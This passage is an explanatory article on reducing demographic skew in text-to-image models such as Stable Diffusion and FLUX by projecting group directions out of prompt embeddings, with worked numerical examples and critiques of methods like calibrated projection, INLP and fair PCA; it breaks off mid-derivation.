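# Debiasing text-to-image generation by projecting group directions out of prompt embeddings

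## How does a prompt steer the image, and where does demographic skew come from?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are well-known examples whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a nurse", mentions a person without naming a gender or race. When a model generates many images from such a prompt, the people in them often come overwhelmingly from one group. One family of remedies works on the vectors (lists of numbers) into which the model converts the prompt. Without changing the weights, these methods estimate the directions along which the vectors of demographic groups differ, remove those directions with a linear operation called a projection, and pass the result to the part of the model that generates the image.

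### From words to image

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that current systems share. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, a generator produces a compressed image from them, and a decoder expands that image into pixels.

Software first cuts a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then adds a marker at each end and pads the sequence to 77 positions. Its text encoder gives each position a vector of 768 numbers. Two common text encoders are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, and T5, which Google trained on text alone. Both mix information between positions, so the vector for "nurse" also reflects the words around it. In CLIP, the vectors at positions after "nurse" also contain some information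 about that word.

The encoder outputs the prompt embedding, which can take two forms. The token-level embedding keeps one vector for each position, in this example a table of 77 rows and 768 columns. The pooled embedding is a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a projection method for Stable Diffusion 3, defines it as the average of the token vectors. FLUX.1-dev instead uses the vector at one special summary position of CLIP, according to *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026).

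The generator is usually a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the standard recipe. Training mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1, where the image is almost clean, to near 0, where it is almost pure noise. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the noisy image, the noise level $t$ and the prompt embedding $c$. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, predicts the noise and removes some of it, typically repeating these steps a few dozen times. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image.

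Given the prompt "a nurse", an image model draws a different nurse for each sample of starting noise. The prompt therefore fixes a probability distribution over images. Demographic skew is a property of that distribution, so detecting it takes a large sample, such as a hundred images, rather than a single picture of a female nurse.

Token-level vectors act on the generator through attention. At each denoising step, the network computes a matching score between each patch of the emerging image and every token vector. It converts each patch's scores into weights that add up to one, then feeds the weighted mixture of token information into that patch. A patch that is becoming a uniform can draw mainly on "nurse", while a patch of wall draws on other tokens. The pooled vector instead scales and shifts the network's internal values in the same way across the whole image.

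### Guidance

Left to itself, a diffusion model follows the prompt rather loosely. Most systems strengthen the prompt with classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

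At a guidance scale of $w=1$, the guided prediction equals the prediction with the prompt. Larger values extrapolate beyond it, away from the prediction without the prompt. Fu and colleagues use $w=7$ for Stable Diffusion 3.

Guidance strengthens whatever the prompt implies, including what it implies about gender. Rahman and colleagues note that, in an idealised reading, guidance samples pictures in proportion to $p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$, where $p(x)$ is how likely the picture is in general and $p(c\mid x)$ is how well it fits the prompt. Suppose half of all pictures of people show women, and a picture of a woman fits "nurse" three times as well as one of a man. At $w=1$ the odds are 3 to 1, or 75% women. At $w=2$ they are 9 to 1, or 90%. At $w=7$ they exceed 2,000 to 1.

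Real models stop well short of that, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* that unmodified models do drift further towards the majority group as the guidance scale rises. They also proved that the idealised distribution would keep its group ratio at every scale if the fit between picture and prompt had the same distribution within each group. An occupation with a strong gender stereotype does not meet that condition.

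### What audits find

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images with four generations of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and five neutral phrasings for each. DeepFace, an automatic face classifier, labelled 76.4% of the people as men and 59.1% as white. In the images, programmers were 97 to 100% male. Scientists were 82 to 99% male, although women hold 48% of such jobs in US labour statistics. Men appeared in 35 to 42% of the nurse images but make up 13% of registered nurses in the same statistics. The overall share of men rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 77.3% in 2.1 and 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, so newer versions brought no steady improvement.

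The overall figure is more reliable than the figures for single occupations. For example, Gupta and Brown report 76 to 83% men among teachers in the three older models, while *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) found mostly female teachers in four models, one of them from the SDXL family. Different prompt wording may explain part of the gap, since Gupta and Brown's results varied considerably with the wording. In their study, one of the two authors checked DeepFace by hand on only 50 images and agreed with it on 48.

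Commercial systems are also skewed, though not all in the same direction. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, collected 3,200 images from two closed models with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 93.7% women, while GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men. DeepFace classed about 96% of the people from each model as white. Changing the wording of the prompt could reverse GPT Image 1.5's majority, with "a human being" producing 99.2% men and "someone" producing 72.5% women.

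Researchers usually test for demographic skew with prompts about occupations, but it also appears in images of everyday life. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran 3,217 neutral prompts about activities, objects and places through five models and kept about 2.29 million images. Women appeared mostly in scenes of care and human contact, while men appeared mostly in technical or physical work.

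### Two sources of skew

The gender skew in images generated from "a photo of a nurse" can come from the text encoder, the generator, or both. The encoder may place "nurse" nearer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". The generator may also have learned to draw mostly women when it receives the "nurse" embedding, because most of its training pictures of nurses showed women. It could do this even if the encoder put "nurse" exactly midway between "female nurse" and "male nurse", because the embedding would still identify the subject as a nurse.

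Two studies offer evidence that the text encoder contributes to the skew. In *FAIRT2V*, a study of text-to-video models, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2026) encoded 16 occupations in neutral, male and female wordings. They built a common gender axis from the differences between the male and female versions and scored each neutral prompt by its position on that axis. They then generated 100 videos for each of four occupations. As the scores predicted, CEOs and doctors came out mostly male, and nurses and teachers mostly female. *LightFair* (2025) compared 80 occupations, with 500 images each, and found that the more an occupation's CLIP distances to male and female images differed, the more skewed its generated images were.

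The evidence from Zhong and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that the encoder is the primary source of the skew. The generator learned from captioned pictures with much the same stereotypes, so embeddings and videos would agree whichever part caused the skew. The agreement can also be weak. *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) found only a mild correlation between CLIP's gender lean and the output of Stable Diffusion 2.1 across 146 professions.

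The same authors ran the experiment that best isolates the encoder's effect. They trained a small diffusion model from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and generic people, with equal numbers of men and women in each category. Only the word embeddings were skewed by gender. "Nurse" had a cosine similarity (a measure of closeness) of 0.44 with "woman" and 0.26 with "man", while "philosopher" was closer to "man". After training, women made up 59.6% of the nurses the model generated, 44.6% of the philosophers and 50.4% of the people drawn for "person". This suggests that a skewed embedding can skew the output even when the training pictures are balanced.

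The tilt is modest, though, and the samples are small. Two reviewers discarded images they could not judge, which left 109 nurses and 130 philosophers. The nurse result is about two standard errors from an even split, and the philosopher result is within the range of chance. The tilt is also far smaller than the skews that audits report for programmers or scientists, so the training images could account for much of those skews.

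Kuchlous and colleagues add a theorem on how the closeness of two prompt embeddings could affect the images. They assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that a change in the embedding changes the network's prediction by at most $L$ times as much. If "nurse" lies within $\varepsilon/(L\sqrt{T})$ of "female nurse", where $T$ is the length of the denoising process, then the two prompts give image distributions that differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the largest gap in the probability of any outcome. When $\varepsilon$ is small, practically every nurse generated would be a woman. Kuchlous and colleagues call this closeness an extremely strong requirement, so the theorem describes a limiting case and does not predict the split for an ordinary prompt.

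Attempts to measure how much each stage contributes to the skew have been less successful. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *Generated Bias*, used CLIP to score how male or female a concept appears in text and in generated images. They took the gap between the sizes of the two scores as the diffusion stage's contribution. In both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2, the gap averaged 0.01 for concepts stereotyped as male and 0.05 for those stereotyped as female. *LightFair* made a similar comparison for six occupations and concluded that the generator amplifies the encoder's skew. Both comparisons are doubtful because distances between two texts and distances between two images need not share a scale. Mandal and colleagues also discard the sign of the gap, so a generator that weakened the skew could score the same as one that strengthened it.

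We can't tell from this what percentage of the skew comes from the encoder and what percentage comes from the generator. A clean split may not exist, because the generator learned its associations from the encoder's vectors and would have learned different ones from a different encoder.

Sampling settings also affect skew. Kim and colleagues separate the skew a model shows without guidance from the skew that guidance adds. If the target is 50% women, and a model draws 60% without guidance and 75% at the user's chosen guidance scale, they would count 10 percentage points as model bias and 15 as guidance bias. The model bias figure still combines the effects of the encoder and the generator. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept Stable Diffusion 2.1 unchanged and varied the number of denoising steps for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of images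 matching the male stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, and generally rose with more steps.

Roos and colleagues also caution against calling every skew an amplification of the training data. They cite Seshadri and colleagues, who found that much of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion comes from a mismatch between detailed training captions and short test prompts that leave gender out. Accounting for this mismatch removed most, but not all, of the amplification.

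### Why edit the embedding

The prompt influences the image only through its embedding. The generator uses the same embedding vectors at every denoising step, so editing them once beforehand affects every step. The generator also responds strongly to gender information in the embedding. When Zhong and colleagues put "male" or "female" in the prompt, the people in the videos consistently matched, so the generator can draw male nurses. But an embedding with no gender signal may not yield an even mix, because the generator's learned default for "nurse" remains in its weights.

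Projection is practical because it doesn't require retraining the model. Fu and colleagues estimate their projection matrix from a small set of prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer", and then apply the same matrix to prompts outside that set. Multiplying 77 vectors of 768 numbers by a square matrix takes about 45 million multiplications, once per prompt. This is very little computation compared with running the generator in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has roughly 860 million weights and, with guidance, runs twice at every denoising step.

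Whoever applies the matrix must be able to take the vectors out of the encoder and put the altered ones into the generator. Fu and colleagues had to extend the standard Stable Diffusion 3 software to do this. They list this kind of editing as "black-box compatible", but that is true only in the sense that it does not change the generator's internals. Users of a closed service, which accepts text and returns a picture, cannot apply a projection, although the company that runs it could.

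## How does projection onto a null space remove a group signal?

Projection treats the demographic signal in a prompt embedding as a direction and removes the part of the embedding that lies along it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each embedding has three numbers rather than 768. Prompts about men average (3, 1, 0), matching prompts about women average (1, 1, 0), and the neutral prompt "CEO" has the embedding (2.6, 1, 4). The two averages differ only in the first number, so that number represents gender. The second represents something both sets of prompts share, perhaps the presence of a person, and the third represents the business setting. The first number for "CEO" is 80% of the way from the female average to the male average.

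### Directions and null spaces

A direction is a vector of length 1. The male average minus the female average is (2, 0, 0), and shrinking it to length 1 gives the group direction $u=(1,0,0)$. To find how far an embedding extends along $u$, we take its dot product with $u$, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds the products. For "CEO", the result is 2.6.

Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their dot product is zero. A subspace contains every vector that can be made by scaling and adding a given set of vectors. One vector produces a line through the origin, and two that are not parallel produce a plane. The orthogonal complement of a subspace contains every vector orthogonal to all the vectors in that subspace. In the example, the complement of the gender line is the plane of vectors whose first number is 0.

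The null space of a matrix $M$ is the set of vectors $v$ for which $Mv=0$. If the rows of $M$ are group directions, $Mv$ lists the dot products of $v$ with those directions. The null space is then their orthogonal complement, the set of vectors with no component along any of them. Projecting an embedding onto this null space replaces it with the nearest such vector.

In the example, the group direction coincides with one coordinate, so setting that coordinate to zero would have the same effect. In real embeddings, the group signal is usually spread across many coordinates. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, compared the two methods on CLIP embeddings of face photographs, which have 512 coordinates. A linear classifier identified gender correctly in 94.7% of the original embeddings. Replacing the 100 coordinates most predictive of gender with constants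 lowered this only to 94.0%, whereas projecting out five directions lowered it to 67.7%, where chance is 50%. Projecting out a single direction left it at 92.9%, so the choice and number of directions matter a lot.

### The projection formula

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, use the standard formula. The vectors to remove form the columns of a matrix $A$, and the projection matrix is

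$$P = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

where $A^\top$ is $A$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Applied to an embedding $c$, the factors work from right to left. With the single column (2, 0, 0) and the "CEO" embedding, they do the following:

- $A^\top$ takes the dot product of $c$ with each column, here $2\times2.6=5.2$.
- $(A^\top A)^{-1}$ corrects for the length of the columns and for any overlap between them. Here $A^\top A=4$, so it divides 5.2 by 4 and gives 1.3.
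- $A$ turns that number back into a vector, $1.3\times(2,0,0)=(2.6,0,0)$, which is the part of "CEO" that lies along the group direction.
- $I$ supplies the original embedding, and the subtraction leaves (0, 1, 4).

The factor $(A^\top A)^{-1}$ corrects for the length of the columns, so the column (2, 0, 0) gives the same matrix as (1, 0, 0). If the columns already have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another, this factor is the identity matrix and $P=I-AA^\top$.

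Applying $P$ twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the first application leaves nothing along the group direction. The projection can't be reversed. If "male CEO" were (3, 1, 4) and "female CEO" were (1, 1, 4), both would become (0, 1, 4), and no later step could recover the difference. The projection also shortens any embedding that has a component along the group direction, so the length of "CEO" falls from 4.87 to 4.12.

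### Origins in word embeddings

The method came to image generation from work on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-number word vectors that a program had learned from Google News articles. They combined the differences within ten word pairs, such as "she" minus "he", into one gender direction $g$. They then split each word vector $w$ into two parts:

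$$w = w_g + w_\perp,\qquad w_g=(w\cdot g)\,g$$

Their "neutralize" step discards $w_g$ and rescales $w_\perp$ to length 1. Apart from the rescaling, this is the formula above with $g$ as the only column of $A$. They credit a researcher named Schmidt with independently proposing a simpler version, which removes one gender dimension for each word pair.

Removing $g$ also changes how similar neutral words are to one another. In the original vectors, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". When Bolukbasi and colleagues removed $g$ and rescaled both vectors, the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" fell by 67%, which they took as the share due to gender.

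Bolukbasi and colleagues neutralized only words that should not imply a gender, and left the gender component in words such as "brother" and "queen". Image methods that apply one matrix to every prompt don't exempt such words.

### Differences or raw averages

Suppose $A$ holds the two group averages themselves, (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), instead of the difference between them. Combining these can produce any vector whose third number is 0, including (0, 1, 0), the content that both groups share. The formula now subtracts 0.8 of the male average and 0.2 of the female average from "CEO", a total of (2.6, 1, 0), which leaves (0, 0, 4). This removes the shared "person" content along with the gender component.

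The middle factor $(A^\top A)^{-1}$ corrects for the overlap between the two averages. Without it, the program would subtract the component along each average separately, count the shared part twice and end up at (−1.84, −1.68, 4).

Centring prevents the loss of shared content by subtracting the midpoint of the group averages, (2, 1, 0), from each average before building $A$. The results, (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), lie on the same line as the difference between the group averages, so only gender is removed. In general, the differences between the averages of $G$ groups span at most $G-1$ directions, while the raw averages can span $G$. Centred averages always contain one redundant column, so $A^\top A$ has no inverse. In practice, a program drops that column or computes orthogonal directions that span the same subspace.

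One version of fair PCA, a form of principal component analysis that allows only directions on which the group averages coincide, centres the group labels instead. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, label each example $z_i=1$ or $z_i=0$ according to its group and subtract the average label $\bar z$. For $n_1$ examples in one group and $n_0$ in the other, out of $n$ in total, the sum that defines their null space works out as

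$$\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)\,x_i = \frac{n_0n_1}{n}\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $x_i$ is an embedding and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the group averages. The right-hand side is a multiple of the difference, so the two averages coincide after projection. Unequal group sizes change the multiple but not the direction. Equal averages do not rule out that a nonlinear classifier can still recover the group from other patterns.

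Fu and colleagues build FairImagen on this version, but the group matrix in their paper is $B=Z^\top X$ with uncentred labels. $X$ has one prompt embedding per row, and $Z$ marks each prompt with a 1 under its own group and a 0 elsewhere. Each row of $B$ is then the sum of one group's embeddings, which points in the same direction as that group's raw average. In the example, projecting onto the null space of $B$ gives (0, 0, 4). This removes any direction separating the group averages, as Fu and colleagues say, but it also removes the average the groups share.

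We can't tell from the paper's formula exactly what FairImagen's software computes. Many PCA programs first subtract the overall average from every row of $X$, which gives the same null space as centring the labels. If the software centres neither the embeddings nor the labels, it removes one direction too many, and this avoidable step, rather than the removal of gender or race, could cause some of the loss of prompt content that Fu and colleagues report. Anyone who reuses the method should check this by counting the removed directions, since there should be only one for two groups.

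Raw prompt embeddings overlap heavily. Chuang and colleagues compared prompts describing two hair colours with prompts describing men and women, and found cosine similarities between 0.77 and 0.85. Projecting out a vector removes a share of an embedding's squared length equal to the squared cosine between the two, so projecting out either the male or the female prompt would remove 59 to 72% of a hair-colour prompt's squared length. A direction built from the difference between groups can overlap far less. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.08 between 327 occupation words and their gender direction, and a word with that cosine would lose only 0.6%. The two studies used different kinds of encoder, so the comparison is rough.

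Chuang and colleagues' own $A$ contains raw prompt embeddings, and their results with this projection alone were mixed. They used CLIP to classify photographs and recorded accuracy for the group it classified least accurately. With the smaller of two CLIP encoders, projection raised that accuracy from 39.6% to 48.1% on photographs of birds, but lowered it from 75.9% to 61.4% on hair colour. The 61.4% may be a copying error, since the hair-colour results (61.4% for the worst group, 86.4% on average and a gap of 25.0 points) are identical to those for the larger encoder on the bird photographs. With the larger encoder, worst-group accuracy on hair colour fell only from 72.8% to 71.1%.

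Chuang and colleagues attribute the weak results to imprecise estimates of the unwanted directions. Loss of shared content is another possible cause. A variant that skipped the raw projection and only shrank the differences between matched prompts did well on hair colour, which fits this explanation, but it did worse on the birds. For image generation, they left out the raw projection because they wanted to balance the group information rather than eliminate it.

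### Why zero is not neutral

Even when $A$ holds only the difference, projection moves the "CEO" embedding too far, to (0, 1, 4). The male and female averages have gender coordinates of 3 and 1, so the midpoint is 2, and a coordinate of 0 lies beyond the female average. The original embedding was slightly nearer to the male average, at a distance of 4.0 compared with 4.3 for the female average. After projection, it is 5.0 from the male average and 4.1 from the female average.

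Real embeddings can be off-centre in this way. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both fell on the female side of zero along their gender direction, with "female" further out. Setting a word's gender coordinate to zero therefore moves it past "male". They corrected for this in a separate "equalize" step, which places the two words of each pair at equal distances on either side of zero.

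For prompt embeddings, the remedy is to put back the midpoint's component along the removed directions. With $\mu$ as the midpoint of the group averages, the edited embedding is

$$c' = Pc + (I-P)\mu$$

In the example, $(I-P)\mu$ is (2, 0, 0), so "CEO" becomes (2, 1, 4), which is 4.1 from both group averages. Adding the same vector to every prompt cannot restore any difference between prompts that the projection removed. The midpoint should be the average of the group averages, not of all the prompts. With three male prompts for every female one, the average over all prompts would have a gender coordinate of 2.5 instead of 2.

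Restoring the midpoint does not fix the problem with using raw averages. For example, suppose the prompt "an empty boardroom", which mentions no person, has the embedding (2, 0, 4).

| Removed | Midpoint restored? | "CEO" (2.6, 1, 4) | "An empty boardroom" (2, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | No | (0, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Difference | Yes | (2, 1, 4) | (2, 0, 4) |
| Both raw averages | No | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 4) |
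| Both raw averages | Yes | (2, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 4) |

Removing the raw averages makes the two prompts identical. Adding the midpoint back keeps them identical and only restores the concept of a person to the boardroom scene.

Zhao and colleagues use the same correction, but their neutral point is the average of the embeddings whose group was hardest for a classifier to predict. They tested it by using three image-and-text encoders to classify photographs into 52 occupations. Compared with projection alone, adding the neutral component raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points and barely changed the disparity between groups. The gains are small relative to the standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points, and the test did not involve generating images. An image generator may be more sensitive to the correction, because it was trained on unedited embeddings and may never have received one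 with a gender coordinate of 0.

Fu and colleagues generated images after moving the projected embedding for a firefighter prompt by varying amounts along the gender direction. The images changed from mostly men to mostly women at slightly positive values, on the female side of zero. They attribute this to a surplus of male prompts in the set used to estimate the projection. An off-centre zero could produce the same pattern, and so could a generator that draws male firefighters by default. If the generator's default is responsible, restoring the midpoint between the group averages would not be enough to balance the images, because the even split would lie elsewhere.

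## How are the group directions estimated from prompts?

The projection formula needs a group direction, which researchers estimate from the embeddings of example prompts. This is difficult because most examples also mention things other than a group. The invented example can show the problem if its third number is now positive for a business setting and negative for a hospital.

| | Male | Female | Neutral |
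|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | (3.6, 1, 4) | (1.6, 1, 4) | (2.6, 1, 4) |
| Nurse | (2.4, 1, −4) | (0.4, 1, −4) | (1.4, 1, −4) |

The male and female averages are still (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), so the first number still represents gender and its midpoint is 2. The neutral prompt "CEO" is 0.6 from that midpoint on the male side, and "nurse" is 0.6 from it on the female side. The two occupations differ by 8 in the third number, while the two genders differ by only 2 in the first, so an estimator that confuses occupation with gender can make a large error.

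### Group prompts and gendered words

The simplest method embeds a few prompts that name a group and uses the resulting vectors as the directions to remove. Chuang and colleagues used six such prompts in their test on hair colour, including "A photo of a man" and "A photo of a female celebrity". They say these directions are unreliable because a small set of prompts gives an imprecise estimate and some attributes are hard to describe in a few phrases. The directions are also unreliable because raw embeddings contain content that the groups share.

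*Discovering and Mitigating Biases in CLIP-based Image Editing*, by Tanjim, Singh and colleagues (2024), instead applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the embeddings of gendered words. PCA finds the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most. With $g_1,\dots,g_K$ as the leading directions, the method subtracts the component of an embedding $t$ along each one and rescales the result to length 1:

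$$t' = t-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{t\cdot g_k}{\|g_k\|^2}\,g_k$$

For race, they ran the same procedure on word lists from two earlier datasets.

PCA's weakness is that it ranks directions by how much the examples vary along them, whatever causes the variation. For the four group-specified prompts in the table, it would rank (0.16, 0, 0.99) first, a direction that is almost entirely occupation. Removing that direction would make "CEO" and "nurse" nearly identical and leave 99% of the distance between "male CEO" and "female CEO". Lists of gendered words avoid occupations, but "king", "mother" and "boy" also differ in rank, family role and age. Bolukbasi and colleagues reduced this problem by using the differences within matched pairs.

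Tanjim and colleagues tested the method on systems that edit pictures according to a prompt, using 40 pictures for each of 14 professions. They measured how much editing changed a classifier's gender scores for the person shown. With InstructPix2Pix, an editor based on Stable Diffusion, removing the gender and race components reduced the average change from 0.35 to 0.29. But a second classifier's score for the requested profession also fell, from 0.35 to 0.15, so the edited pictures showed the profession much less clearly. On faces edited with StyleCLIP, an older system, the change in gender scores fell from 0.30 to 0.24, while the profession score fell only from 0.20 to 0.18.

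Fu and colleagues criticise PCA on gendered words as too aggressive because it does not protect the rest of the prompt, but their own gender experiment provides little support for this criticism. Images made with the PCA method matched their prompts slightly better than FairImagen's did (0.782 against 0.771 on a CLIP-based score), although they were less balanced by gender.

### Matched pairs and the calibrated projection

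Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the named group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels most of what "doctor" contributes. A good matrix should then send both prompts to nearly the same place. Starting from the raw projection $P_0$, they look for the matrix $P$ that minimises

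$$\|P-P_0\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|Pv_k\|^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs, and $v_k$ is the difference between the two embeddings in pair $k$. The first term keeps $P$ close to $P_0$, and the second penalises any difference that remains within a pair. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to the second term. Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution, with no iterative training:

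$$P^*=P_0\Big(I+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}v_kv_k^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The singular value decomposition shows what the inverse does. It takes all the pair differences and finds a set of orthogonal directions, each with a singular value $\sigma$ that measures how much the pairs differ along it. The calibration then multiplies an embedding's component along each direction by

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda\sigma^2/m}$$

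The component along a direction stays the same if no pair differs along it ($\sigma=0$) and shrinks towards zero if many pairs do. In the example, both pairs differ by (2, 0, 0), which gives $\sigma^2=8$ and $m=2$. With $\lambda=1$ the factor is 1/5, so the gender coordinate of "CEO" falls from 2.6 to 0.52. With $\lambda=500$ the factor is 1/2001, which is practically a full projection.

For image generation, Chuang and colleagues leave out $P_0$ and only shrink the group component. This is not strictly a projection, because applying it a second time shrinks that component again.

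They also show that, for a prompt with embedding $z_0$, the shrinking step finds a nearby vector whose dot products with the embeddings of "male doctor" and "female doctor" are as similar as possible. If those two embeddings have the same length, equal dot products also mean equal distances, so zero is the neutral point for the pair and the off-centre problem from the previous section doesn't arise. CLIP embeddings have equal lengths when the software rescales them to length 1, as it usually does when comparing texts with images.

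In the hair-colour test, which uses the CelebA set of celebrity photographs, calibration with only two matched pairs raised the smaller CLIP encoder's worst-group accuracy to 82.2%. The unmodified encoder reached 75.9%, and raw projection reached 61.4%. Worst-group accuracy after calibration depended little on $\lambda$, rising from 80.7% at $\lambda=200$ to 82.2% at $\lambda=1000$.

This recovery shows that lost content alone can't explain raw projection's fall to 61.4%, because the calibrated matrix in this test still contains $P_0$ and so can't bring back any shared content that $P_0$ deleted. Imprecise directions or a copying error remain possible explanations.

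For image generation, they asked GPT-4 for 100 occupations, fitted the matrix on 80 and tested it on the other 20. With $\lambda=500$, the average distance between the male and female versions of an unseen occupation fell from 0.54 to 0.16, almost as much as for the occupations used in fitting (0.56 to 0.14). The distances between racial groups fell less for unseen occupations, from 0.69 to 0.26.

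The remaining 0.16 probably reflects differences that vary by occupation. If naming a gender moved every occupation's embedding in exactly the same direction, $\lambda=500$ would have left a distance below 0.004. Instead, about 9% of the squared distance remains ($(0.16/0.54)^2\approx0.09$), so roughly nine tenths of the gender difference is common to the occupations tested and the rest is specific to each occupation. For race, about 14% remains.

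### Repeated classifiers

Zhao and colleagues find their directions with iterative null-space projection (INLP), which uses a linear classifier instead of matched prompts. Their method, Subspace Projection Debiasing (SPD), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group from the embeddings.
2. Turn the classifier's weight vectors into orthogonal directions of length 1.
3. Project the embeddings onto the null space of those directions.
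4. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings, and repeat until it does no better than chance or the number of removed directions reaches a chosen limit.

INLP needs labels but not pairs, so it can use any collection of labelled texts or pictures. Its weakness is that the direction that best predicts a group is often not the direction in which the group averages differ. In the example, the best classifier uses the direction (1, 0, −0.15), because subtracting 0.15 times the third number cancels each occupation's own lean and makes gender easier to predict. If we project out that direction, the male and female averages still differ by (0.04, 0, 0.29), about 15% of the original distance, so a second classifier can still predict gender. Projecting out the difference between the averages would make them equal in one step.

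Zhao and colleagues concluded that the gender signal is spread over several directions after finding that removing one INLP direction hardly reduced a classifier's ability to predict gender. But *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from embeddings, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess once the group averages are equal. With two groups, removing one direction is enough to make the averages equal. INLP may therefore need several directions because of how it chooses them, not because of how CLIP represents gender.

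Removing extra directions can also make CLIP worse at matching photographs to captions. When Zhao and colleagues tested this, the unmodified encoder ranked the right photograph first for 57.2% of captions, compared with 57.0% after removing five directions and 55.3% after removing ten. Their index of gender skew in the search results fell from 0.188 to 0.118 with five directions removed and to 0.117 with ten, although its standard deviation was about 0.09. They removed five directions for all their main tasks.

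After the projection, SPD restores the neutral component described in the previous section, using the average of the examples whose group a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) was least sure about. The idea comes from *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (Jung, Jang and Wang, 2024), which replaces 50 individual coordinates with such averages. In a caption search with another encoder, XVLM, that method ranked the right photograph first for 73.8% of captions, compared with 71.6% when the same coordinates were filled with zeros and 81.4% for the unmodified encoder. The averages therefore recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy lost with zeros.

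### Text or image embeddings?

SPD fits separate directions for each encoder. Zhao and colleagues test how well a classifier can still predict gender, race and age using embeddings of photographs from FairFace, a collection of labelled faces. However, their table of running times also lists direction extraction for two CLIP text encoders and for the text encoder of CoDi, one of their two image generators. The table omits the other generator, Stable Diffusion XL.

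The SPD paper doesn't name the text data used to fit the directions. It follows the evaluation setup of Jung and colleagues, who used FairFace for image encoders and online biographies from the Bias-in-Bios dataset for text encoders. SPD's text directions therefore probably come from biographies, which differ a lot from short prompts such as "a photo of a nurse". The classifier results on FairFace don't measure how much gender information SPD removes from prompt embeddings.

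Directions fitted on photographs may not work on text. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, describe the "modality gap", in which CLIP's image embeddings form one cluster and its text embeddings form another. If the gap were a constant shift, it would cancel when we subtract one group average from another, so the group direction could carry over to text, but the neutral average would not, because it includes the shift. Also, Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes its token-level vectors from a point before CLIP maps text into the space it shares with images, so a direction from that space does not directly apply to those vectors.

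### From zero covariance to fair PCA

Ordinary PCA reduces an embedding of $D$ numbers to $k$ numbers by keeping the $k$ directions along which the embeddings vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, the reduced version of embedding $x_i$ is $U^\top x_i$. Fair PCA adds a condition about the group label $z_i$, which is 0 or 1.

Ideally, no function of the reduced embedding could predict the group at all. Kleindessner and colleagues show that a linear projection can't always achieve this. They therefore consider only linear functions and require only zero covariance with the label, so that the function's value does not tend to rise or fall with group membership. The derivation takes four steps:

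1. A linear function of the reduced embedding has the form $w^\top U^\top x_i+b$. Its covariance with the label is zero when $\sum_i(z_i-\bar z)(w^\top U^\top x_i+b)=0$, where $\bar z$ is the average label.
2. The constant $b$ drops out, because the deviations $z_i-\bar z$ add up to zero.
3. The condition must hold for every choice of $w$, which is possible only if $U^\top\sum_i(z_i-\bar z)x_i=0$.
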